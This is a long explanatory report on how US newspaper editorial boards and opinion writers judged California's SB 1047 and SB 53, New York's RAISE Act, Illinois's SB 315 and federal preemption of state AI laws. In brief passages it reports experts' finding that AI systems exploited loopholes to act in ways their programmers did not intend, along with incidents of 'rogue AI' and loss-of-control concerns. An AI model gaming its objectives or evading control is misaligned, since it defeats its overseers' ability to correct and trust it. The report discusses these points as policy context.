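# How US newspaper editorial boards judged state frontier AI bills and federal preemption

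## What do the state frontier AI bills require, and what counts as a newspaper's position on them?

Frontier AI bills would regulate the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time, known as frontier models. US states have moved ahead of the federal government. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder successor, SB 53. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315. Members of Congress and the White House tried to block state AI laws. Newspapers argued about the bills and the attempts to block state laws, and some took official positions in editorials, which speak for the paper itself.

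The bills focus narrowly on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or to damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars or more, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. They don't cover deepfakes or biased hiring software, so an editorial demanding action on deepfakes isn't evidence of a paper's position on SB 1047.

### What the bills require

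State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The text in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and build in a way to shut the model down. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. Above all, it had to take reasonable care and could not release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm."

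That duty of reasonable care made SB 1047 more than a disclosure law. In deciding whether a developer had met it, a court could consider the quality of the developer's protocol and compare it with competitors' protocols, so a developer could lose in court even if it had followed its own protocol exactly.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law does not specify how safe a model must be. Lawyers and legislators call this kind of rule a transparency requirement, meaning a duty to publish safety plans and report incidents, as distinct from liability for harm.

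New York's law has a more complicated history, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed one text on the understanding that another would replace it. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), resembled SB 1047 in an important way, because it barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul objected that the bill lacked specificity. According to Route Fifty's news report *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), her opening offer copied SB 53 almost word for word, and legislators then won back some stricter terms. Hochul signed the June text on 19 December 2025. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The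 amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the earlier article and replaced it with a new one.

Illinois built on both laws and added an audit requirement. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Maggie Dougherty (2026) reported on 6 July 2026 that Governor JB Pritzker had signed the bill. The law firm Latham & Watkins dates the signing to 7 July, a day after Dougherty's report, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

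| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, June 2025 text | RAISE Act, amended text | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fate | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025, pending amendment | Agreed December 2025, signed 27 March 2026 | Signed July 2026 |
| Computing power used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
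| Money test | Training cost over $100 million (over $10 million for large fine-tuned versions) | Company revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Over $100 million in computing costs, for the model and for the developer in total | Company revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Company revenue over $500 million for the main duties |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
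| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Outside audit | Yearly, from 2026 | None | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Highest civil penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%; damages on top | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
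| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after becoming law, a date the amendments moved | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits 1 January 2028 |

The bills' rules on incident reports differ more than they appear to in the table. SB 1047 and the amended RAISE Act both set a 72-hour deadline, but they define incidents differently. SB 1047 required a report if the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had yet been harmed. The June RAISE text had a similar rule. New York's amendments kept the 72-hour deadline but removed much of what it covered. Under the amended act, as under SB 53 and the Illinois law, unauthorized access to the weights counts as an incident only once it results in death or bodily injury.

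The financial test also changed, from the cost of the model in SB 1047 to the revenue of the company in SB 53. A start-up that spent $200 million training a model past the computing threshold, but had little revenue, would have been subject to all of SB 1047's requirements for developers. Under SB 53, the same company must publish a short transparency report, report serious incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not have to publish a framework. A claim that "the California bill" burdens small companies is therefore unclear unless it specifies which bill.

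Penalties fell more than any other provision between SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047's ceilings of 10% and 30% of training cost come to $10 million and $30 million for a model at the bill's $100 million floor, the same figures as in the New York legislature's June text. SB 1047's ceilings would have risen with the size of the training run, but its penalties applied only where a violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53's ceiling of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it.

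The audits in SB 1047 and SB 315 also check different things. California's auditor would have examined compliance with a list of duties that included reasonable care. The Illinois auditor checks mainly whether a developer has published the required documents and followed its own framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, bars the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. Latham & Watkins still calls the Illinois audit a significant new obligation with no counterpart in the other two laws in force.

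The measures fall into two groups, and New York's RAISE Act moved from one to the other as it was amended. SB 1047 and the June text of RAISE barred companies from releasing dangerous models. The three enacted laws instead require companies to disclose how they are addressing the dangers and to follow through on what they disclose. This approach has support even at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that does not generally favor regulation. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. A newspaper could therefore oppose SB 1047 and welcome SB 53 without contradicting itself. The date of an editorial also matters, because a New York board writing in the autumn of 2025 was judging a much stronger bill than one writing the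 following spring.

### Preemption and moratorium

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides state law that conflicts with it. Congress can replace state rules with a federal rule, or it can override them without replacing them.

SB 53 preempts local rules in the same way that a federal law with its own standard would preempt state rules. It overrides any rule that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and applies the state's rule instead.

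A moratorium, such as the ten-year ban Congress considered in 2025, bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a fixed period without setting a federal standard in the meantime. It is one form of preemption, but much of the argument about preemption concerns other proposals.

The state bills' drafters expected Congress to act eventually. Both California texts do not apply where federal law preempts them. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also let state officials accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. The Illinois Senate's version allows this only if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

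An editorial board's opinion of a state bill does not establish its opinion of federal preemption, or vice versa. A board that attacks a moratorium may still want a single national law, and a board that wants a single national law may want a strict one. A board that defends California's right to legislate may think SB 53 is a poor law and still think Congress should leave it alone until Congress has something better.

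### Who speaks for a newspaper

Most large American newspapers keep their opinion pages separate from their newsroom. The editorial board, a group of opinion editors and writers, commonly answers to the publisher rather than to the editor in charge of news. The board discusses a subject and settles on a position, and usually one member drafts the editorial. It runs without an individual's byline, often signed "The Editorial Board." Practice varies, and a publisher or owner may join the discussion or overrule the board. The published editorial is the paper's stated position regardless of who decided it.

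Other opinion articles express only the views of the people who sign them. An op-ed is a signed article by an outside writer, and a column is a signed article by a regular contributor, on staff or syndicated. Some columnists also sit on editorial boards, but a column under their own name still gives only their own view. Editors choose op-eds partly to publish views the board does not hold, so a paper's op-eds are a poor guide to the board's views.

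Editorials and op-eds are easy to confuse, as two *Los Angeles Times* articles supporting SB 1047 show. The paper's editorial board backed the bill on 22 August 2024, a week after Wiener amended it in response to industry advice and a week before the final vote. On 19 September, the paper published *California's AI safety bill is under fire*, which urged Newsom to sign the bill. The byline and author note identify this article as an op-ed by Herbert Lin, a senior research scholar at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, so only the August editorial counts as the newspaper's position.

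Lin granted that the companies' objections were not frivolous and that the bill probably needed further amendment. But Lin argued that a veto would leave opponents content with no law and with little incentive to help write another, while an imperfect law would give them every incentive to help fix it. Newsom vetoed the bill ten days later, and Lin's forecast proved partly right. California did get another law exactly a year after the veto, but it was much weaker, and Route Fifty attributes significant changes in it to pressure from AI developers.

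One passage in the op-ed also describes SB 53 better than SB 1047, the bill Lin was defending. Lin wrote that industry would put forward its own view of reasonable care, and government would make sure that industry did what it had said. Under SB 1047, a company's own view would only have been evidence in court.

On 21 September 2024, two days after Lin's piece, an article in *The Washington Times* (2024) called on Congress to preempt state AI laws. It was written by James Erwin, federal affairs manager for telecommunications at Americans for Tax Reform, an advocacy group that campaigns against taxes. The article is good evidence of what someone at that group wanted, but it does not establish the newspaper's position, although a careless indexer might record it that way.

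Erwin warned of a "patchwork," the common name for differing state laws that a company must obey at the same time, and argued that AI development is plainly interstate commerce, which the Constitution empowers Congress to regulate. As a precedent, Erwin cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which imposed a three-year moratorium on taxes and fees on internet service. Erwin argued that Congress could likewise claim exclusive authority over AI and then choose not to use it. That would block state laws without putting federal rules in their place, and Erwin was more candid about this than is usual. Erwin also noted that Congress later made the internet moratorium permanent, which shows that a moratorium can outlast its original term.

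Erwin's article, which is an op-ed and not the paper's own editorial, is less reliable on the bill it attacked. Erwin wrote that SB 1047 would make developers liable for "harmful" uses of their models, which wrongly implies that any harm would count. The bill set the threshold for critical harm at mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

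Reprints cause the opposite error, counting one position as two. In 2025, a Massachusetts daily reprinted a *Seattle Times* editorial on the proposed moratorium. Reprinting an editorial does not necessarily mean agreeing with it, so this one counts once, for *The Seattle Times*, whose board made the argument.

### Gaps in the record

Even with these rules, American newspapers' positions are hard to count. Many papers keep editorials behind paywalls that show only a headline and a few lines. That is seldom enough to identify a position, because boards often support a bill on conditions, or oppose it while calling for a different one, and the conditions tend to come near the end. Archives are also incomplete, because newspapers move or remove old web pages, and the library databases that might fill the gaps do not hold every paper's editorials. Editorials from papers with open websites are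 therefore easier to find, whatever position they take.

Many papers seem to have published no editorials on the state frontier AI bills. Editorial boards also have schools, housing and the next election to write about, and some dailies no longer have a working board. When a search finds nothing, it is accurate to say that no editorial was found, but not that the paper was neutral or never wrote on the subject.

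Second-hand reports can fill some of these gaps, but they are biased too. A bill's sponsor has good reason to quote the editorials that praised it and none to circulate the hostile ones, and lobbyists against the bill do the opposite. A press release may be enough to show that an editorial exists, but it is weak evidence of what the whole editorial argued and no evidence about the editorials it leaves out.

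## How did California's newspapers judge SB 1047 and then SB 53?

Few editorials on either bill were found from California's newspapers, though many of the affected companies are based in the state. The *Los Angeles Times* endorsed SB 1047 in an editorial that explains its reasoning at length. The Southern California News Group, which publishes *The Orange County Register* and several other dailies, seems to have leaned against it, but the only evidence is a single clause in a columnist's article. No editorial from any California paper was found on SB 53, the bill that became law.

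### The *Los Angeles Times* endorses SB 1047

The Los Angeles Times editorial board called SB 1047 "an important first step" in *Why California should lead on AI regulation*, published on 22 August 2024. Its editorial first described the alarm that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Microsoft, Google and Meta rushed to release competing systems. In spring 2023, more than a thousand researchers and industry figures signed an appeal for AI labs to pause development of the most advanced systems for six months, and technology executives urged lawmakers to write rules. Wiener began discussing a bill with industry experts amid this alarm.

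By starting there, the board based its claim about danger on the views of people who work in the field, which is reasonable for editorial writers who cover many subjects. But the experts disagreed, and the board itself listed researchers among the bill's opponents. Someone could also sign a letter asking for a pause and still think SB 1047 was a bad law. Expert alarm is a reason to do something, but it supports this particular bill only if the bill would reduce the risk. On that question, the board offered little beyond another letter, in which some of the field's pioneers told Newsom that the bill was light-touch relative to the danger.

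The board described SB 1047 as an attempt to prevent catastrophe, unlike the dozens of other bills then before the legislature on issues such as election misinformation and artists' rights. It covered the testing and safeguards for the most powerful models, the attorney general's power to sue developers who failed to take reasonable care, the protection for whistleblowers, and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for start-ups and academics. Its account of the lawsuits is a little loose, and a reader might wrongly conclude that carelessness alone was enough for a penalty.

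Eight of California's members of Congress had written to Newsom the week before, asking him to veto the bill if it passed. They thought it premature and too concerned with hypothetical risks, and they wanted legislators to address existing harms, such as deepfakes in election advertisements and revenge porn. The board replied that plenty of good bills addressed those harms, but that future harms still needed to be prevented. That answers the call to focus on existing harms instead, since a legislature can pass a law on deepfakes and another on biological weapons in the same session. Newsom went on to sign more than a dozen AI bills that September. The objection that the risks were hypothetical is harder to answer, because a law against a sufficiently improbable catastrophe imposes burdens and has almost no benefit. The board did not say how likely it thought such a harm was, and relied instead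 on the experts who were calling for action.

The board argued against waiting because legislators were still trying to catch up on data privacy and the harm done by social media. It added that technology executives habitually welcomed regulation in public and then lobbied fiercely against each actual proposal. OpenAI fits that description well, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for AI regulation in May 2023 and the company opposed SB 1047 a year later. The comparison with privacy and social media is weaker. Those harms were visible and growing before legislators acted, so they show the danger of responding slowly to known problems, whereas SB 1047 dealt with harm that had not happened. Acting too late would be far worse in that case, but legislators also had much less evidence for deciding what the law should require, which Newsom later gave as one of his reasons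 for the veto.

The board's biggest concession was that the federal government would ideally lead on AI, to avoid a patchwork of state policies. It still defended a state law, arguing that Congress had shown itself unable or unwilling to regulate big technology companies. Federal bills on data privacy and children's online safety had stalled for years, and House Republicans had already said they would support no new AI regulation. California had passed its own laws on net neutrality, data privacy and children's online safety, and the board saw no reason to treat AI differently.

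The board concluded that passing SB 1047 would put pressure on the federal government to set standards, which could then supersede California's, and that the law would serve as a backstop until that happened. The backstop argument is better supported because it doesn't depend on Congress. The board's own examples weaken the argument about pressure, since California had legislated on privacy and children's safety, yet the federal bills on both subjects had stalled. A House majority opposed to any AI regulation was also unlikely to respond to such pressure.

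The board also assumed that a federal law displacing SB 1047 would put a standard in its place. Less than a year later, Congress was considering a moratorium that would have blocked state laws without setting one. The board wanted a national standard and a backstop until it came, so it would have had reason to dislike the moratorium, but this editorial predates the proposal and doesn't show what the board thought of it.

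The board reported one objection without answering it. Companies, investors and some researchers had said that SB 1047 would hold developers liable for harm that users caused, that developers would share fewer models as a result, and that innovation in California would suffer. The board asked only what the right balance was between encouraging innovation and protecting the public. It could have answered at least part of the objection by pointing out that the bill counted only catastrophic harm, so a developer would not be liable for everything a user might do. The objection is stronger for companies that let anyone download their models, since they cannot monitor or withdraw copies running on other people's computers. The board also did not explain why training cost and computing power were a good way to identify dangerous models, or how a court would decide what care was reasonable in an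 industry with few settled standards.

On 8 August the Los Angeles Times (2024) ran an opinion article on whether SB 1047 was a necessary step, but it carries no editorial label, so it does not count as the board's view. The paper's news report *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* listed the Times editorial board among the bill's supporters, along with Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk.

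### The Southern California News Group

Steven Greenhut is a newspaper columnist and Western region director of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Soon after the veto, he complained in *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*, an article for the conservative magazine *The American Spectator*, that Newsom had signed some dubious AI bills that year. He added that those laws at least dealt with actual problems rather than imaginary ones, as a Southern California News Group editorial had explained.

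No copy of that editorial was found. Its title, date and wording are unknown, and Greenhut's clause about it is too short to reconstruct its argument. No other editorial by the group on SB 1047 was found.

The clause is good evidence that the group published an editorial on the narrower AI laws of 2024 and saw some merit in them. It is weaker evidence of what the board thought of SB 1047. Greenhut was writing about the veto of that bill, so the remark about imaginary problems is plainly aimed at it, but the remark may be Greenhut's own interpretation, and the board may not have discussed the bill. Both the News Group's board and the *Los Angeles Times* board saw value in laws on present harms. The *Times* board thought that those laws left a serious danger uncovered. If the contrast in the clause was the News Group board's own, that board would have thought that the danger was not real.

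The *Register* did publish a full argument against the bill, though from a columnist. The column ran while SB 1047 was on Newsom's desk, and the libertarian magazine Reason reprinted it as *California Lawmakers Think They Can Outsmart AI*. The columnist, an R Street employee, accused legislators of hubris. The columnist had watched lawmakers at a hearing in another state pass vaping devices around, apparently bewildered, and doubted that California's lawmakers understood something as complicated as an AI model. The column also quoted a letter in which R Street and other groups pointed out that nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. The columnist thought California would be foolish to chase away an industry that could easily build in Austin or Seattle.

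That last point is hard to reconcile with another that opponents made. Greenhut wrote that SB 1047 would have become the de facto national standard, and Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported the same for *Fortune*. If companies nationwide had to meet California's standard, an office in Austin would not have spared them much. The *Register* column also misleadingly credits the August 2024 amendments with removing provisions that exposed companies to lawsuits by the attorney general. The bill that reached Newsom still allowed such lawsuits.

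The *Register* columnist and the *Times* board held fairly similar views on the federal role. The columnist quoted Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that if the models really were dangerous, regulating them was a job for the federal government. The *Times* board would also have preferred federal regulation. They differed on what should happen if Congress does nothing, a question the *Register* column does not answer.

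In the *Spectator*, Greenhut criticized Jim Wood, a Democratic member of the Assembly who had admitted to knowing very little about AI but said he would rather risk getting it wrong than have nobody do anything. Greenhut called this a misguided way to make rules, because a mistake by California could derail a technology with large benefits. This is the best reply in the two articles to the *Los Angeles Times*, whose board had also argued that California needed a law because Congress had not acted, without spending much time on whether SB 1047 was well made.

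### Papers with no known position

Searches found no editorial on SB 1047 or SB 53 from *The Mercury News* of San Jose or its sister paper, the *East Bay Times*. This is weak evidence that they published none, because the searches returned no pages at all from *The Mercury News*'s website or the Southern California News Group's sites. The searches did not cover the *San Francisco Chronicle*, *The Sacramento Bee*, *The San Diego Union-Tribune* or *The Press Democrat* of Santa Rosa, so their positions are unknown. The *Chronicle* is the most regrettable omission because it is the main daily of the city that Wiener represents and where several leading AI companies are based.

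The *Sacramento Bee*'s *Now that Trump has undone the AI Executive Order, California must lead* could be mistaken for an editorial from its headline, but it is an op-ed by a state senator and doesn't show what the *Bee*'s own board thought. A California Senate website lists it among op-eds. The senator wrote it after President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, and wanted California to follow the example of the European Union's AI Act.

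### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though he accepted much of the *Los Angeles Times*' argument. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He also wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress failed to act.

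Newsom objected to the bill's design, which the *Times* board had barely defended. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. A large model performing the most basic function would have faced the same stringent standards as one helping to run a power grid. He wanted any law to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence about what they can do and how fast that is changing.

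One of the first two objections implies that SB 1047 covered too little, and the other that it covered too much. They are consistent only if the law should regulate systems by their use and not their size. Greenhut's R Street colleague Adam Thierer took that view, arguing that regulation should address real-world outputs and performance, not underlying capabilities. That rule makes sense for hiring software, where the harm depends on how an employer uses it, but it works less well for biological weapons. Someone seeking help with a pathogen could ask an ordinary chatbot that the company had deployed in a setting that looked harmless.

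Newsom contrasted SB 1047 with the bills he had just signed, which he described as regulating "specific, known risks." This resembles the distinction Greenhut attributed to the Southern California News Group, but Newsom never called the catastrophic risks imaginary. He agreed with the *Los Angeles Times* that the danger was real, though he sided with the bill's opponents on whether to sign it.

How the boards received the veto is mostly unknown, because no editorial clearly about it was found. The News Group's lost editorial might be one, if the board wrote it after 29 September, but Greenhut did not date it. Greenhut wrote that other media outlets were aghast at the decision, but he quoted news coverage from *Politico* and *The Washington Post*, so his remark does not show what editorial boards thought. Newsom told the *Los Angeles Times* that month that SB 1047 was a rare kind of bill,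 where the outcome depended on how persuasive the last caller had been. There is no sign that an editorial influenced his decision.

### From the working group to SB 53

After demanding evidence, Newsom appointed a group of experts to provide it. He asked them to develop workable guardrails from a science-based analysis of frontier models, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, a September 2025 press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

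The group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published its final report on 17 June. It found that in those three months evidence had grown that AI models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that people could lose control of AI systems. The group wrote that the companies' own reports showed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories." Wiener's office chose that passage for a press release promoting his bill, which was unlikely to include the report's caveats. However, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, gives a similar account. In KQED's summary, the experts noted that AI systems had found loopholes allowing them to behave in ways their programmers did not intend. They also warned that competition was undermining safety and that government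 had to intervene to prevent a race to the bottom. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, reported that the group also found the companies were resisting transparency and oversight.

In 2024, the *Register* columnist had dismissed catastrophic harm as theoretical. That was still literally true in June 2025, because nobody had caused mass casualties with an AI model. But the *Los Angeles Times* board had argued for acting before such an event, and the governor's own experts now reported that the capabilities that would make one possible were improving.

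The experts called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, under the motto "trust, but verify." They did not recommend reviving SB 1047 or endorse any specific bill. Wiener wrote SB 53 to match these recommendations, and an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) traced the bill from the veto through the working group. By then, the state Senate had passed an earlier version 37–0.

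The *Los Angeles Times* had praised SB 1047's safeguards, whistleblower protections and CalCompute. SB 53 kept the last two and turned the safeguards into plans that a company must publish and follow. It dropped the duty of reasonable care, and Wiener's office stressed that the bill created no new liability for harm caused by AI. This removed the objection about liability that the *Times* board had reported but never answered.

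SB 53 did not meet Newsom's first objection to SB 1047. The law he signed a year later uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for large companies, so a small, specialized and dangerous model still falls outside it, as it would have under SB 1047. A crude threshold arguably matters less when crossing it only means having to publish documents. But if the threshold had been the decisive problem, it would probably have changed. The biggest changes were to liability and the size of the penalties, which companies had fought hardest.

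Industry opposition softened accordingly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became the first major AI company to endorse SB 53. Meta, which had opposed SB 1047, called the new law a positive step. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, still opposed it.

### The boards in 2025

Searches found no editorial on SB 53 from either board that had taken a position in 2024, the Southern California News Group or the *Los Angeles Times*. The search for the News Group had the same weakness as before, and none was aimed specifically at the *Times*. If the boards did stay silent, the reason might be that several members of the *Times* board had resigned in the autumn of 2024, or that Meta found SB 53 acceptable, which left any board less conflict to write about.

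It is hard to infer from the boards' views on SB 1047 how they would have judged SB 53. The *Times* board's reasons for a state law (prevent harms before they happen, don't wait for Congress, provide a backstop) apply equally to SB 53, but a board could accept all of them and still find SB 53 too weak to be much of a backstop. The News Group's view is even harder to infer. A board that regarded catastrophic risk as imaginary might have opposed any law about it, or might have been indifferent to one that mainly required paperwork.

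R Street writers did comment in 2025, in a different tone than before. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, a column on that year's AI laws, opens with two paragraphs about the risk of exposed trade secrets, heavy compliance burdens under SB 53, and some critics' view that the law penalizes paperwork rather than harmful outcomes. The columnist then discloses that ChatGPT largely wrote those paragraphs and endorses its summary. The columnist goes on to call most of the year's new AI laws "manageable for the industry," but warns that many small burdens could stifle ideas over time and says a federal approach would be better. The columnist considered AB 1064, which would have restricted children's use of companion chatbots, the worst bill. Newsom vetoed it.

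Greenhut's *Newsom Goes Easy on AI* also concentrates on the chatbot bill. It calls SB 1047 "a convoluted mess," but it does not name SB 53 or cite any News Group editorial, so it does not establish the News Group's position.

The complaint that SB 53 is about paperwork is awkward for opponents of SB 1047. Critics who want the law to punish harmful outcomes rather than regulate procedures are asking for some form of liability, and SB 1047 had tied its penalties to actual or imminent harm. Removing most of that link led to the paperwork complaint against SB 53. Someone who wanted no AI-specific law at all could consistently object to both bills, and the R Street columnist more or less took this position, saying that government should regulate AI "as little as possible."

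### The audit laws of 2026

Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, according to *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI systems. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) also describes this framework. AB 1405 requires a state agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits needed to comply with state law.

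CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that Newsom's office said the state had set the nation's first standards for independent AI audits. Illinois had enacted a yearly audit requirement two months earlier, so the claim is fair only if it refers to standards for auditors as a profession. Even then, Illinois already had rules on auditors' conflicts of interest.

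One search found no editorial on SB 813 or AB 1405 from any California paper, but the old dispute over a patchwork of rules continued. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because California would be setting its own audit rules while national and international standards were still taking shape. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. The *Los Angeles Times* board had hoped a California law would encourage roughly this behavior, although OpenAI had other reasons to want a single national rule.

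On 18 September 2026, Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, for the nonprofit news site CalMatters, that the governor had responded to alarm over incidents involving rogue AI by ordering state agencies to draft new safety rules. These were to include a "kill switch" like the one in the bill he had vetoed. Two months later he proposed giving the state emergency authority to shut AI systems down. According to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), the plan would also set baseline safety standards for developers, require outside oversight and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models, while the 2026 proposal would let the state do so, a stronger power than anything the *Los Angeles Times* had endorsed two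 years before.

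## What did New York's newspapers say about the RAISE Act?

Even less is known about the views of New York's editorial boards than about those of California's. No editorial on the RAISE Act was found from the *Daily News*, the *New York Post*, *Newsday*, the Albany *Times Union* or *The Buffalo News* since the bill passed in June 2025, either before or after Governor Hochul signed it that December. The *Times Union* ran an op-ed against the bill and *The Buffalo News* ran one for it. *Newsday*'s Michael Dobie wrote about AI regulation, but as a columnist rather than for the editorial board.

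The searches were too limited to show that the five boards were silent. *Newsday* and the *Times Union* were each searched with only one query, and the search for *The Buffalo News* was never completed. The *Times Union* is the most serious gap because it is the state capital's daily paper, so legislators and the governor's staff would probably have seen anything its board wrote about a bill they were negotiating.

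### What was at stake between June and December

The boards had six months to comment. The bill passed, and most Republicans and nearly every Democrat voted for it, according to one of its sponsors in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Hochul then had until 31 December to act, and the bill would have died if she had done nothing.

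Industry groups began lobbying Hochul almost at once. On 17 June, Hedger (2025) wrote to her on behalf of NetChoice, a trade association that campaigns for free enterprise online. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger warned that the act would contribute to a patchwork of state rules and misplace liability on developers. The liability complaint had a basis in the June text, which banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The patchwork was still a prediction, because no other state had yet enacted a safety law for frontier models that New York's rules could conflict with.

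That changed in September, when Newsom signed SB 53. Hochul could now copy a law that the largest companies already had to obey. On 9 December, she sent legislators a marked-up version of their bill. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported, citing people who had reviewed the draft, that she had replaced the original text with language nearly identical to California's. The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, reported that she had also cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for any violation. She and the sponsors had ten days to agree.

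Reporters differed on how closely Hochul was following the industry's wishes. According to The American Prospect, her changes moved the bill toward what industry groups had demanded since it was introduced. The magazine also noted that Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had opposed the bill for months, and Tech:NYC, the New York technology industry's lobbying group, had recently held fundraisers for her. But Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported, citing sources, that the rewrite went further than Tech:NYC had asked. The group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and Hochul's version did not reflect those preferences.

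Both accounts can be true. The fundraisers show that opponents of the bill had access to the governor, but they don't show that she wrote the new text to please them. If she had simply been taking Tech:NYC's advice, she would presumably have kept the wording it liked. Copying California wholesale makes more sense if her main aim was to make the two states' laws match.

The case for matching laws is reasonable. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) described the remaining differences between the New York and California laws as minor but meaningful, and considered their overwhelming convergence more important. A company that can use largely the same safety plan in both states has much less reason to complain about a patchwork of state laws.

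But Transformer said a law identical to California's would be largely redundant, because the big developers already had to meet the same requirements there. The main difference would be that New York's attorney general could punish violations too. One of the publication's sources saw little difference between signing the rewritten bill and vetoing it. The source was right that Hochul's first draft would have required little of companies beyond what California already required, but exaggerated, since a second enforcer is useful if the first is slow or unwilling to act, and New York's law would survive if California repealed its own.

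Any editorial board that took a side on the rewrite would have had to weigh these two concerns against each other, because bringing New York's law closer to California's meant it added less to the patchwork of state laws but also less to public safety.

The sponsors won back part of what Hochul had removed. The agreed version restored the 72-hour reporting deadline and higher fines for repeat violations, and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. It left out the ban on releasing dangerous models.

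Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described New York and California as setting de facto safety rules for frontier companies while Congress struggled to agree on national standards. The New York State Senate's press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, quoted Senator Andrew Gounardes calling the law "an enormous win" and accused lobbyists and venture capitalists of spending millions to kill or weaken the bill. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Assemblymember Alex Bores, the other sponsor, said the law had "raised the floor for what AI safety legislation can look like." OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the law.

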